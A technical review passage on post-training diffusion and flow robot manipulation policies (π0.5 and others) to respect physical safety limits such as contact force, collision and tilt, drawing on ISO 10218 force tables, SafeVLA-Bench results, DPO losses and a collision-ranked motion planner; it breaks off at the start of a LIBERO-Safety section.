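# Post-training diffusion and flow robot policies to respect physical safety limits in manipulation

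## Diffusion and flow policies, and the physical limits they must respect

Robot manipulation is the use of robot arms and hands to grasp, move and assemble objects. In much current research, a learned *policy* controls the arm. The policy is a neural network that takes in the robot's observations, usually camera images and joint angles, and outputs the next motions. Most such policies learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task dozens or hundreds of times, and the network learns to reproduce the recorded motions. A *diffusion policy* generates a motion by starting from random numbers and repeatedly removing noise. A *flow policy* also starts from random numbers, but moves them along a learned velocity field until they form a motion. Either kind can complete its task and still hit a neighbouring object, press too hard or tip what the gripper carries. *Post-training* is further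 training of an existing policy, called the *base policy*, before deployment. Post-training for safety should bring the policy's motions within physical limits while preserving its skill.

### From noise to motion

Training a diffusion policy begins by spoiling good data. Take an action a that a person demonstrated in situation s, draw Gaussian noise ε, and mix the two:

a_t = α_t a + σ_t ε, with t between 0 and 1.

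The numbers α_t and σ_t follow a fixed schedule. At t = 0 the demonstrated action is intact, and near t = 1 almost nothing but noise remains. The network, written ε_φ, receives the noisy action, the observation and the noise level t, and has to predict the noise. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, a post-training method for diffusion policies, give the usual loss, which is the average of

‖ε_φ(a_t, s, t) − ε‖²

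over demonstrated actions, noise draws and noise levels.

Learning to predict noise gives a diffusion policy an estimate of the *score*, the gradient of the log density of noisy actions, which it needs for sampling. For a known clean action a, the noisy version a_t follows a Gaussian with mean α_t a and standard deviation σ_t. The gradient of its log density is −(a_t − α_t a)/σ_t², which equals −ε/σ_t, where ε is the added noise. Many clean actions could have produced the same a_t, and a network trained with squared error learns to predict the average noise across them. So −ε_φ/σ_t, where ε_φ is the network's prediction, approximates the score, which points towards actions that are more likely under the demonstrations. (Wu and colleagues print the relation without the logarithm and the minus sign, but both are needed.) The score matters for safety training because adding a second gradient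 to it, such as that of a safety cost, changes which actions the policy generates.

Sampling reverses the corruption. The sampler starts from pure noise and uses the predicted noise to compute a rough estimate of the clean action, (a_t − σ_t ε_φ)/α_t. It then mixes that estimate with slightly less noise than before and repeats until t reaches 0. Different random starts can lead to different motions, which is much of the appeal of these policies. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the policy can pick a side, whereas a network that predicts the average action would steer into the obstacle.

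A flow policy in its commonest form uses the schedule α_t = 1 − t and σ_t = t, so that a_t travels in a straight line from the action to the noise. The velocity along that line is ε − a. The flow-matching loss is the average of

‖v_θ(a_t, s, t) − (ε − a)‖²,

where v_θ is the network. To generate an action, the sampler starts from noise at t = 1 and takes short steps back to t = 0, each of length δ and each subtracting δ · v_θ(a_t, s, t). Many papers run time in the other direction and flip the sign. The two families are closer than they look: with this schedule the noise is approximately a_t + (1 − t) v_θ, and the score follows from the noise. Wu and colleagues therefore treat diffusion and flow policies as one class, and a method that works on the score should carry over from one to the other.

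A sample is usually an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions, rather than a single command. In *How Well do Diffusion Policies Learn Kinematic Constraint Manifolds?*, Foland, Cohn and colleagues (2025) trained a two-armed policy that reads the last two observations and predicts the next 16 actions. The robot executes eight of them before the policy runs again. Each action has 16 numbers (seven joint angles and a gripper command per arm), so one sample is a point in 256 dimensions. Chunks can make the robot less safe. If the arm touches something unexpected at the second step, the commands for steps three to eight do not change. And because the control system interpolates between predicted actions, the commands in between can break a constraint that the predicted ones respect.

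Four base policies recur in the experiments on safety. Diffusion Policy, which Chi and colleagues introduced in 2023, set the pattern of generating whole action chunks from camera images by removing noise. 3D Diffusion Policy (DP3) works from a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional points measured by a depth camera. RDT-1B is a diffusion model with roughly a billion parameters for two-armed robots that follow written instructions. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Its action part uses flow matching.

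### Which limits geometry can settle

These policies control motors only indirectly. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates action generation from actuation-level control, which turns actions into position, velocity or torque commands for the joints. A policy like the one Foland and colleagues trained outputs target joint angles. The force the arm then applies depends on the controller, the object and anything in the way.

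The limits therefore differ a good deal in what is needed to check them. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a safety evaluation for simulated manipulation tasks, uses eight families of limits, which fit well into four kinds. The table gives some of its thresholds.

| Kind of limit | Example threshold | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | A bystander object moves no more than 5 mm; the arm never touches itself | Shapes and positions of robot and objects |
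| Contact force | No contact above 200 N | A force sensor, or a simulation of contact |
| Joint position, speed and torque | No joint torque above 87 N·m | Position and speed: joint readings. Torque: a sensor or a model of the dynamics |
| Stability | A held object tilts no more than 15° in transport and slips less than 2 cm | Tilt: the object's orientation. Predicting slip: friction, weight and grip force |

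Collision is the most convenient case. Joint angles fix the position of every link of the arm, so clearance to an obstacle can be computed once the obstacle's shape and position are known. A simulator provides these exactly. Exact information that the deployed policy does not receive is called *privileged state*. Clearance also changes smoothly with the joint angles over most of the workspace, so its gradient shows which way to move the arm. How far a struck object moves depends on dynamics, but the displacement is easy to measure afterwards.

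Force is harder, as the simplest model of an impact shows. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct the one behind the safety standards: a mass m_R, the part of the robot's inertia that acts at the point of contact, meets a resting body part of mass m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them for the soft tissue. At greatest compression both masses move at the same speed. The kinetic energy lost by then is ½ μ v², where v is the speed of approach and μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H), and the spring has stored it as F²/(2k). Setting the two equal gives the peak force:

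F = v √(k μ).

With 3 kg on the robot's side, 1 kg on the human side and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, contact at about 1.2 metres per second produces a force of 280 N. At a third of that stiffness, the same motion produces about 160 N. The path through space is identical in both cases, so the two cannot be distinguished by geometry alone.

### How hard a robot may press on a person

The best-known limits on contact force are for contact between robots and people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published them in 2016 in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, which distinguishes *quasi-static* contact, where the robot clamps a body part against something else, from *transient* contact, where the body part can recoil. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists the values that ISO adopted.

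| Body region | Clamped | Brief impact |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No higher value |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | No higher value |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 320 N |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 420 N |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N |

Although DGUV gives limit values for the head, it says the workplace should be laid out to prevent contact with it. Pressure limits apply alongside the force limits, and for clamped hands and fingers they range from 190 to 300 N/cm², depending on the spot. A tool with an edge reaches the pressure limit before the force limit. For example, a force of 140 N on half a square centimetre of the back of the hand is within the force limit but exceeds the pressure limit.

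According to DGUV, the pressure limits come from a study that measured the onset of pain in 100 people. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to stay below the mildest grade on a standard injury scale. DGUV considered them conservative enough but called for further research.

In 2025 ISO folded the specification into its revised standard for robot installations, ISO 10218-2. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition, places the contact limits in Annex M, which is informative, meaning that it gives guidance rather than requirements. Zanella and colleagues confirm that the annex keeps the methods for both kinds of contact unchanged. But *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), which compares the old and new texts, notes that the binding part of the standard refers to the annex and that a new clause requires whoever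 installs the robot to measure contact forces and pressures. The revision also drops the term "collaborative robot" because it treats only applications, not robots themselves, as collaborative.

A companion standard, ISO 10218-1, now has a class for very weak robots. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) lists its conditions as a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a speed of at most 250 mm per second and a force of at most 50 N, which is below even the limit for the face. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, both parts of ISO 10218 have been harmonised standards under the EU Machinery Directive since 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer who follows them is presumed to meet the safety requirements they cover.

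Research on learned policies borrows from this framework loosely. The standard covers industrial workplaces and excludes household and service robots, which many researchers hope to control with VLAs. Its force limits are meant to protect human bodies, but a wine glass or a circuit board can break at forces far below 140 N. The 200 N ceiling in SafeVLA-Bench is not one of the ISO values. Fan and colleagues describe it as a simulator proxy, and their scenes contain no people.

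### Why imitation alone does not teach limits

Both training losses above measure only the distance between the network's output and a target computed from a demonstrated action, with no term for force or clearance. They penalise a one-centimetre error equally in open space and beside a shelf, and equally whether it is towards the shelf or away from it. Careful demonstrations contain safe behaviour, but they do not mark which features of it were essential and which were habit, and they seldom show bad outcomes. As a result, policies that complete more than 90% of their tabletop tasks in SafeVLA-Bench still break a limit in 18–28% of rollouts (recorded attempts).

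Foland and colleagues tested whether enough clean demonstrations would close the gap. In their task, two simulated arms pick up a box between their grippers and carry it from a table to a shelf. While they carry it, the position and angle of one gripper relative to the other must stay fixed, or the arms will squeeze the box, pull it apart or drop it. A locking mode in the remote-control system enforced this to within 10⁻¹⁰ metres during data collection. The researchers then made three worse copies of the data by adding slowly drifting random errors, which averaged 0.40, 1.01 and 2.02 cm and were small enough that the demonstrations still succeeded. They trained 16 policies, using 50, 100, 150 or 200 demonstrations at each of the four quality levels, and ran 200 trials of each. They measured the error in the predicted actions, before the controller or the softness of the grippers could hide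 it.

With 50 flawless demonstrations, the policy missed the constraint by 1.38 cm and 2.04° on average. With 200, it still missed by 1.22 cm and 1.80°, so four times the data reduced the position error by about 12%. Noise in the demonstrations did less harm when there were more of them. At the worst quality level, the position error rose by 6.6% with 200 demonstrations and by 26% with 50. Foland and colleagues conjecture that a diffusion policy averages out errors that have no consistent direction. A policy trained on 100 demonstrations with real arms missed by 0.81 cm and 1.04°, and completed the task in 73% of trials.

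The policies ranked differently on task success than on constraint error. The policy trained on 50 clean demonstrations achieved more full successes than the one trained on 200 of the noisiest, although its constraint error was slightly larger. Compliant grippers and a firm grasp absorbed the mismatch, so the robot still delivered the box, but the forces that the error put on the box were not recorded.

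The study covers one task with one kind of action, and its constraint is an equality, so any deviation is a violation. A limit such as "stay two centimetres clear of the shelf" allows a margin, and a policy with an error of a centimetre could meet it if the demonstrators kept well away from the shelf. Precise insertion, narrow shelves and two-handed carrying leave no room for such a margin. For these tasks, the study gives little reason to expect that more imitation, at the scale of a few hundred demonstrations, will keep a policy within its limits.

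### Costs, budgets and the meaning of a limit

To train on a limit directly, one has to write it down as a number. The standard framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step the robot is in a state s, takes an action a, and moves to a new state with some probability. It collects a reward r(s, a) for progress on the task and pays one or more *safety costs* c_k(s, a), which grow as a physical limit comes near or breaks. The problem is then to

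maximise E[Σ r(s, a)] subject to E[Σ c_k(s, a)] ≤ d_k for every k,

where E is the average over rollouts, the sums run over the steps of a rollout, and d_k is the *cost budget*. The usual way to solve it is to subtract the costs from the reward with a weight λ, the *multiplier*, and to raise λ while the policy overspends.

Post-training often has no task reward to hand, only the base policy. Wu and colleagues therefore drop the reward and ask for the policy closest to the base policy among those within budget. They measure closeness by the *KL divergence*. For a new policy π and a base policy μ it is

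D_KL(π ‖ μ) = the average of log π(a|s) − log μ(a|s) over actions a drawn from π.

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and it increases less when the new policy drops old behaviour than when it adds new behaviour. If the new policy abandons half of the base policy's behaviour and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69, which is modest. If the new policy instead favours an action that the base policy almost never took, the divergence can become enormous. Keeping the divergence small therefore works much better when the base policy already does the task safely some of the time than when it has no safe way of doing it.

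The constraint above limits an average. Suppose the cost is the peak force of a rollout and the budget is 20 N. A policy that presses with 10 N in 99 rollouts and with 500 N in the hundredth averages 14.9 N, which is within budget. A *per-step limit* instead requires c_k(s, a) ≤ d_k at every step of every rollout, so this policy fails it in the hundredth rollout. The ISO limits work this way, and DGUV counts the requirement as unmet if a single reading exceeds the force or pressure value.

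Changing the cost reduces the difference but does not remove it. If the cost is 1 for a rollout that breaks the limit and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of a violation, and a budget of zero would amount to a hard limit. But training only estimates that probability from a finite number of rollouts. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that diffusion models spread some probability across the whole action space, which makes strict compliance difficult even after safety training. A yes-or-no cost also treats 201 N and 500 N alike under a 200 N limit, so Fan and colleagues additionally score how far the worst violation in each rollout exceeded the limit.

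### Between pretraining and run time

Engineers can impose such limits at three stages. Before or during pretraining, they can collect only safe demonstrations or build the limits into the training objective. Wu and colleagues argue that this takes extensive expert work for each task and can narrow what the policy learns. At run time, a filter can inspect each action and block or alter it before the motors respond. This is a natural way to enforce a per-step limit, but the filter needs the current positions of obstacles, which tends to require extra sensors or perception models on every robot.

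Post-training falls between the two. It can use privileged state in a simulator, or extra instruments on a single laboratory robot, to compute costs and train the policy's weights on them. The deployed policy doesn't receive these costs, and runs on its ordinary cameras at its ordinary speed. However, training that pushes too hard towards safety can erase the skill, because without a task reward, nothing corrects a policy that drifts into unfamiliar states. And once the weights are fixed, whether the policy respects the limits in a new kitchen or on a new assembly line depends on how well the training generalises, since nothing checks its actions before they reach the motors unless someone adds a separate check.

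## Preference training on safe and unsafe successes: the SafeVLA-Bench study

A policy trained by imitation often learns several ways to do the same task, some safe and some unsafe. Preference training takes pairs of the policy's own rollouts, one safe and one unsafe, and adjusts the network to make the safe one more likely. Fan and colleagues used SafeVLA-Bench to measure how often policies break physical limits while completing their tasks, then tried preference training on π0.5.

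### Success rate and safe rate

SafeVLA-Bench tested 24 existing VLAs in two simulated benchmarks, for a total of 27 combinations of policy and benchmark. LIBERO has a single arm at a table and four suites of ten tasks each. RoboCasa-365 has an arm on a mobile base in a kitchen, and the study used 18 of its task families. Each policy made 800 attempts when tested on LIBERO and 900 when tested on RoboCasa-365. The simulator recorded contact forces, object positions and joint torques at every control step, and a scoring program checked the recordings afterwards.

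Three of the eight families of limits cap contact force at 200 N, each for a different kind of contact. A rollout counts as unsafe if it exceeds any threshold for even one step. A limit applies only to tasks that can be done without breaking it. For example, sliding a wine bottle into a rack requires a tilt of about 60°, so the tilt limit does not apply to that task.

The table shows some of the results. The last column is the safe success rate, which is the success rate minus the rate of unsafe successes.

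| Policy | Benchmark | Success | Safe | Unsafe success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B | LIBERO | 69.4% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 58.6% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | LIBERO | 94.2% | 72.0% | 24.0% | 70.2% |
| π0.5 | LIBERO | 96.6% | 77.6% | 21.4% | 75.2% |
| VLA-Adapter | LIBERO | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.0% | 80.6% |
| π0 | RoboCasa-365 | 32.4% | 44.1% | 12.3% | 20.1% |
| π0.5 | RoboCasa-365 | 42.3% | 51.2% | 19.8% | 22.5% |
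| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | RoboCasa-365 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% | 44.2% |

The unsafe rates of 18–28% among highly successful policies come from LIBERO, where 15 of the 18 policies succeeded more than 90% of the time. VLA-Adapter had the highest safe rate. On RoboCasa-365, 38–56% of each policy's successes were unsafe.

A policy's success rate only weakly predicts its safe rate. Fan and colleagues ranked policies by each rate and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of policy pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Within a suite, τ averaged 0.34, so the rankings agreed on about two pairs in three, compared with one in two by chance. The policy with the highest success rate also had the highest safe rate in only two of the five suites (four from LIBERO, plus RoboCasa-365). Two of the LIBERO policies were trained with reinforcement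 learning, and their safe rates, 76.4% and 78.2%, were well within the range of the others.

The safe rate has a weakness too, because a robot that never moved would score 100%. This hardly affected the results, since robots touched nothing in at most 7.2% of rollouts for any combination of policy and suite, and usually in none. But the safe rate also counts harmless failures the same as safe successes. On RoboCasa-365, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 ranks sixth of nine by safe rate but first by safe success rate.

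### Unavoidable contact and brief peaks

Some of the violations may come from the tasks rather than the policies. On 26 of the 58 tasks that at least three policies could do, every policy that could do the task broke a limit in some of its successes. On one RoboCasa-365 task, moving an item from a drawer to the counter, every successful rollout of every policy was unsafe. The task may require hard contact, or the limit may be too strict for it. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the rates alone are not enough to tell which. Either way, when a policy has no safe successes on a task, there are none for preference training to favor over the unsafe ones.

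The kinds of violation also differ in how long they last. In rollouts that exceeded 200 N, the longest stretch above the limit was typically one control step (50 milliseconds) on LIBERO and four steps on RoboCasa-365. The force rose to the limit abruptly. A bystander object that the robot pushed typically stayed out of place for more than two seconds, and a tilted object typically stayed tilted for one to three seconds.

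Such short peaks are hard to simulate well. MuJoCo, the physics engine behind both benchmarks, resolves contact once per step, which smooths out brief impacts, so their recorded size depends partly on the engine. When Fan and colleagues counted a force violation only if it lasted at least two steps, 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% of those on RoboCasa-365 disappeared. The fifteen most successful LIBERO policies were then unsafe in 10–22% of rollouts instead of 18–28%. The choice of force limit matters at least as much. The average safe rate on LIBERO was 78.1% with the 200 N limit, but would be 60.9% with a limit of 100 N and 87.0% with one of 500 N. Comparisons between policies under the same rules are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute safe rates.

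A small test on a real arm suggests that unsafe successes also happen outside simulation. A low-cost SO-101 arm made 40 attempts to put grocery items in a box, and one of the researchers judged slips and displaced objects from video. Four of the 26 successes were unsafe because the item slid or fell from the gripper too early, though it still ended up in the box. The arm had no calibrated force sensing, so the test could not assess contact force.

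### From preferences to a training loss

The post-training method was *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed for language models. It begins with a familiar trade-off. Suppose that a reward r(s, a) measures how desirable action a is in situation s. The new policy π should earn a high reward while staying close to the base policy μ, so it should maximise

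E[r(s, a)] − β D_KL(π ‖ μ),

where β sets the price of moving away from μ. The best policy has a closed form:

π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which becomes β log Z(s) − β D_KL(π ‖ π*). The first part does not depend on π, and the second is greatest when π equals π*. In words, the best policy takes the base policy's probabilities and multiplies them by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. If β is 0.5 and one action earns 1 more than another, the odds between them shift by a factor of e², about 7.4, in favour of the better one. An action that the base policy never takes stays at zero.

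This formula is of little direct use, because computing Z(s) means summing over every possible action. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by solving for the reward instead:

r(s, a) = β log(π*(a|s)/μ(a|s)) + β log Z(s).

They then assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a judge prefers a⁺ to a⁻ is σ(r(s, a⁺) − r(s, a⁻)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Only the difference between two rewards matters here. Both actions belong to the same situation, so Z(s) cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the two policies and the recorded pair:

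−log σ( β log(π(a⁺|s)/μ(a⁺|s)) − β log(π(a⁻|s)/μ(a⁻|s)) ).

Each term β log(π/μ) is called the *implicit reward* of its action. Gradient descent on this loss raises the probability of the preferred action and lowers that of the other. The updates are largest for pairs whose implicit rewards are still in the wrong order, and they shrink once the preferred action's reward is well above the other's. Training needs no separate reward model and no new rollouts. People usually supply the preferences for language models, but a scoring program can supply them for robot safety.

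### Errors in place of likelihoods

DPO needs the probability π(a|s). A language model computes this directly, but a diffusion policy does not, because the exact probability would require integrating over all the noisy intermediate versions of the action. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes how Diffusion-DPO, a method that Wallace and colleagues devised for image generators, avoids this integral. The method uses Jensen's inequality to derive an upper bound on the loss that splits into single denoising steps. Each step is a Gaussian, whose log probability is a constant minus a scaled squared error. The method can therefore use the error in predicting the noise in place of the negative log probability, so it treats an action as more likely when the network makes smaller errors on it.

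For a flow policy, the error in the predicted velocity plays the same role. *FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a post-training method for flow-based VLAs, uses this error as a tractable proxy for the negative log probability of an action. However, a lower velocity error does not guarantee that the policy will generate the action more often.

Fan and colleagues apply the idea to whole rollouts. Let L_θ(e) be the flow-matching loss of the policy in training, averaged over a few moments drawn at random from rollout e, and let L_μ(e) be the same quantity for the frozen base policy. For a safe success e⁺ and an unsafe success e⁻ from the same starting state, they minimise

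log(1 + exp{β[(L_θ(e⁺) − L_μ(e⁺)) − (L_θ(e⁻) − L_μ(e⁻))]}) + w L_θ(e⁺),

with β = 200 and w = 20. The first part is the DPO loss with errors in place of log probabilities, and the second is ordinary imitation of the safe rollout. Both policies receive the same random noise, so much of the randomness in the errors cancels.

The large β makes the loss sensitive to small changes. At the start of training, the term in square brackets is zero and the first part of the loss equals log 2, about 0.69. If the error falls by 0.005 on the safe rollout and rises by 0.005 on the unsafe one, the bracketed term becomes −0.01 and the first part drops to 0.13, by which point most of the incentive to separate the two rollouts is gone.

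### The π0.5 experiment

The experiment used LIBERO-Spatial, a suite of ten tasks in which the arm picks up a black bowl and puts it on a plate. The tasks differ in where the bowl starts. Each task has 50 official starting states, of which Fan and colleagues used 20 for training, 20 for testing and 10 for validation. They ran the base policy eight times from each of the 200 training states, with different random noise each time, which gave 1,600 rollouts.

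The base policy succeeded in 1,577 rollouts, and 202 of those successes were unsafe, nearly always because the robot had moved a bystander object by more than 5 mm. For 170 of the 202, at least one other rollout from the same starting state was a safe success. Matching these unsafe successes with safe ones produced 607 pairs, since one unsafe rollout can pair with several safe ones. Both rollouts in a pair complete the task, so a success label alone could not distinguish them.

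Two tasks, picking the bowl off a ramekin (a small baking dish) and picking it up from beside a box of cookies, supplied 59% of the pairs. Fan and colleagues therefore drew a task first and then a pair within it, so that the nine tasks with pairs counted equally.

Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two much thinner matrices to selected weight matrices. Training changes only these thinner matrices. One of the two starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the base policy. A run took 1,200 steps and 53 minutes on one H100 graphics processor. They repeated it with three random seeds and tested every resulting policy on the same 200 episodes, which began from states set aside for testing.

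| Policy | Success | Safe | Unsafe success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base π0.5 | 99.5% | 85.0% | 14.5% | 85.0% |
| DPO, seed 0 | 100.0% | 94.5% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| DPO, seed 1 | 97.0% | 89.5% | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| DPO, seed 2 | 99.0% | 88.5% | 11.0% | 88.0% |
| DPO, mean | 98.7% | 90.8% | 8.2% | 90.5% |

On average, preference training raised the safe rate from 85.0% to 90.8% and lowered the success rate from 99.5% to 98.7%. Unsafe successes fell from 14.5% to 8.2% of rollouts, so the safe success rate rose from 85.0% to 90.5%. Safe failures made up at most 0.5% of rollouts with any seed, so the safety gain did not come from abandoning the task. The remaining violations were also milder. Fan and colleagues' severity score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.107 to 0.060 on average.

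### How firm the gain is

With 200 episodes, a safe rate of 85% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 89%. The safe rate for seed 2 falls inside that interval, and the rate for seed 1 is barely outside it. Only seed 0 is clearly better than the base policy on its own. Because every policy was tested on the same episodes, the comparison is somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest.

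The safe rate also varies across seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. With three runs, that spread gives an interval of about ±8 points, which does not exclude 85%. All three runs moved in the same direction, so some improvement is likely, but it could plausibly be anything from a few points to nearly ten. The choice of test episodes also matters a good deal. In the main benchmark, which used different starting states and a shorter time limit, the same base policy had a safe rate of only 75.5% on this suite.

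Part of the gain might have come from further imitation of successful rollouts. To test this, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on successes chosen without regard to safety, which gave a safe rate of 84.0%, and on several selections of safe successes, which gave 86.0% to 88.0%. Each of these figures comes from a single seed. The best is only half a percentage point below the weakest DPO run, so DPO's advantage over imitating safe rollouts is less certain than the averages make it seem. DPO was faster, however, since each imitation run took about 2.4 hours. An earlier DPO run with half as many steps and no balancing between tasks reached 87.5%. It reduced unsafe successes on the ramekin task from 15 to 6 out of 20, but increased them on two other tasks.

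The result also mostly concerns one safety limit, since almost every violation was a displaced object. In the main benchmark, π0.5 exceeded 200 N in only 1% of its rollouts on this suite, and the tilt limit did not apply because the bowls were empty. The two tasks that supplied most of the preference pairs accounted for 24 of the base policy's 29 unsafe successes in the test, and for nearly all of the improvement. The experiment therefore shows that DPO can reduce unwanted pushing in familiar tasks. It does not show whether the same procedure would reduce contact forces or keep a full cup upright, or whether the improvement would carry over to tasks outside the ten.

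### How a policy can game the loss

DPO's main weakness is that its loss depends only on the gap between the policy's errors on the safe and unsafe actions. Suppose the base policy has an error of 0.10 on both. A new policy with errors of 0.09 on the safe action and 0.11 on the unsafe one has the same loss as a policy with errors of 0.50 and 0.52, because the gap is 0.02 in both cases. But the second policy is much worse at producing both actions, including the safe one. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generators, where widening the gap does not necessarily protect the preferred sample. Training can lower the error on the safe action only to zero, but it can always widen the gap by raising the error on the unsafe action, which has no upper limit.

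Wu, Zhang and colleagues saw this happen on a real two-armed robot. To collect preference data, an operator stopped the robot when it was about to go wrong, rewound it a short way and demonstrated a correction. They used the correction as the preferred example and the robot's own continuation as the rejected one. They trained the policy with different combinations of loss terms on a task in which the robot puts cosmetics containers into a holder. They then tested each resulting policy in 100 trials from familiar object positions and 100 from unfamiliar ones.

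| Loss | Success, familiar positions | Success, unfamiliar positions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of corrections | 90% | 75% |
| DPO | 13% | 5% |
| DPO and imitation | 87% | 70% |
| DPO and regularizer | 88% | 81% |
| DPO, imitation and regularizer | 94% | 91% |

With DPO alone, the implicit reward stayed higher for preferred actions than for rejected ones throughout training, even as the policy collapsed. The preferred action's implicit reward fell far below zero, so the policy ended up further from the correction than the base policy was. Adding imitation prevented this drop, but the rejected action's implicit reward kept falling without limit. Success was slightly lower than with imitation alone, although differences of three to five points are within the noise for 100 trials.

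Their remedy is a *proximal regularizer*, a penalty on the implicit reward r of each action, whichever side of the pair it is on:

−½ [log σ(r) + log σ(−r)].

The regularizer is smallest when the implicit reward r is 0, where the new policy and the base policy agree, and grows in both directions. Plain DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected actions' implicit rewards widens, but adding the regularizer gives the loss a minimum at a finite gap. For a single pair with no other loss terms, this minimum is at an implicit reward of about 0.75 for the preferred action and −0.75 for the rejected one. The clearest benefit was in unfamiliar positions, where adding the regularizer to DPO and imitation raised success from 70% to 91%.

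Fan and colleagues used the loss in the third row of the table, DPO and imitation without a regularizer. In early runs with β at 500 and 1,000, they also found that errors rose on both safe and unsafe rollouts, so they chose β = 200. The weights in the loss may explain why the smaller value helped. At the start of training, the preference term pushes the safe error down and the unsafe error up with equal weight, β/2, and the imitation term adds 20 to the downward push. The downward and upward weights are therefore 120 and 100 with β = 200, but 520 and 500 with β = 1,000, so the larger value gives the safe rollout proportionally much less protection. Success fell only slightly after DPO, so the smaller value avoided a collapse over 1,200 steps, though a longer run might still need the regularizer.

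The two rollouts in each of Fan and colleagues' pairs start from the same state and then diverge, so the loss compares actions taken in different situations. The loss also samples moments from the whole rollout, although the push that made it unsafe may have lasted a fraction of a second. In *FlowPRO*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues instead construct a preferred and a rejected action chunk for the same moment, by computing a smooth path from each state on the failed motion back to the corrected one. On four real tasks with two base policies, this gave success rates 3–7 percentage points higher than comparing whole trajectories. They measured only task success and completion time, so any safety benefit is conjecture. SafeVLA-Bench does record the exact step at which a violation occurs, which is the information needed to form such local pairs.

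### Ranking motions by clearance

Collision avoidance offers an easier source of preferences, because a computer can measure the clearance of a planned motion without executing it. *NeurRAFT* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this to post-train a flow-based motion planner for a seven-jointed Franka arm. The planner, which is not a VLA, takes a point cloud of the scene, the arm's current joint angles and a target gripper pose, and generates eight arm configurations. A smooth curve through these configurations becomes the path.

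For each training problem, Tian and colleagues sampled several paths from the pretrained planner and computed the smallest distance between the arm and any obstacle along each path. A negative distance meant the arm penetrated the obstacle. The path with the most clearance became the preferred example and the path with the least became the rejected one, unless their clearances differed by less than a centimetre. This produced 24,125 pairs from one set of training problems and 6,583 from another, without human labels. The simulator provided the exact obstacle shapes, which were needed only during training. The loss combined DPO with continued imitation of expert paths.

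Tian and colleagues count a plan as successful only if it reaches the target without a collision, so their figures are safe success rates. On the hardest of three test sets, with 1,800 problems, a single plan sampled from the planner succeeded 62.5% of the time after further imitation training alone and 76.9% after preference training. Further imitation had barely changed the success rate, so the preferences account for the gain. In normal use, the planner generates many candidates and discards those that appear to collide with the observed scene. With this filter, preference training raised success from 89.6% to 93.6%. The gain is smaller because a large set of candidates usually contains a safe path even without preference training.

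The improvement carried over to a real arm that used three depth cameras. Across more than 500 planning problems, average success rose from 79.7% to 86.0% for the planner trained on one set of expert paths, and from 73.8% to 86.8% for the planner trained on the other. The second planner's success rate on shelves, the most cramped scenes, rose from 53.1% to 75.3%.

This is stronger evidence than the π0.5 experiment provides, but for an easier problem. The planner only has to move the arm through free space, while a manipulation policy must touch some objects and avoid others. Ranking the policy's motions by force requires executing them, either in a simulator that models contact imprecisely or on an instrumented robot.

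The graded score is easier to transfer. When every sampled path for a problem collides, Tian and colleagues can still prefer the one with the shallowest penetration. The π0.5 experiment used yes-or-no labels, which cannot rank one unsafe rollout above another, so 32 of the 202 unsafe successes could not be paired. SafeVLA-Bench already measures how far each rollout exceeds a limit, and Fan and colleagues list training directly on that margin as future work. This would rank a 6 mm nudge above a 20 mm shove. Even then, the pairs would contain only behaviour that the base policy already shows. If none of its rollouts is close to safe, the examples have to come from another source.

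## Fine-tuning on collision-free demonstrations: LIBERO-Safety

When a base policy has no safe rollouts to learn from, the simplest remedy is to collect demonstrations that complete the task while avoiding hazards, and fine-tune the policy on them with the same imitation loss. This requires no safety cost, preference pairs or policy rollouts, because all the information about safety comes from the choice of demonstrations. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this on eight VLAs in simulation, using almost 20,000 demonstrations from a motion planner.

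### Scenes and planned motions

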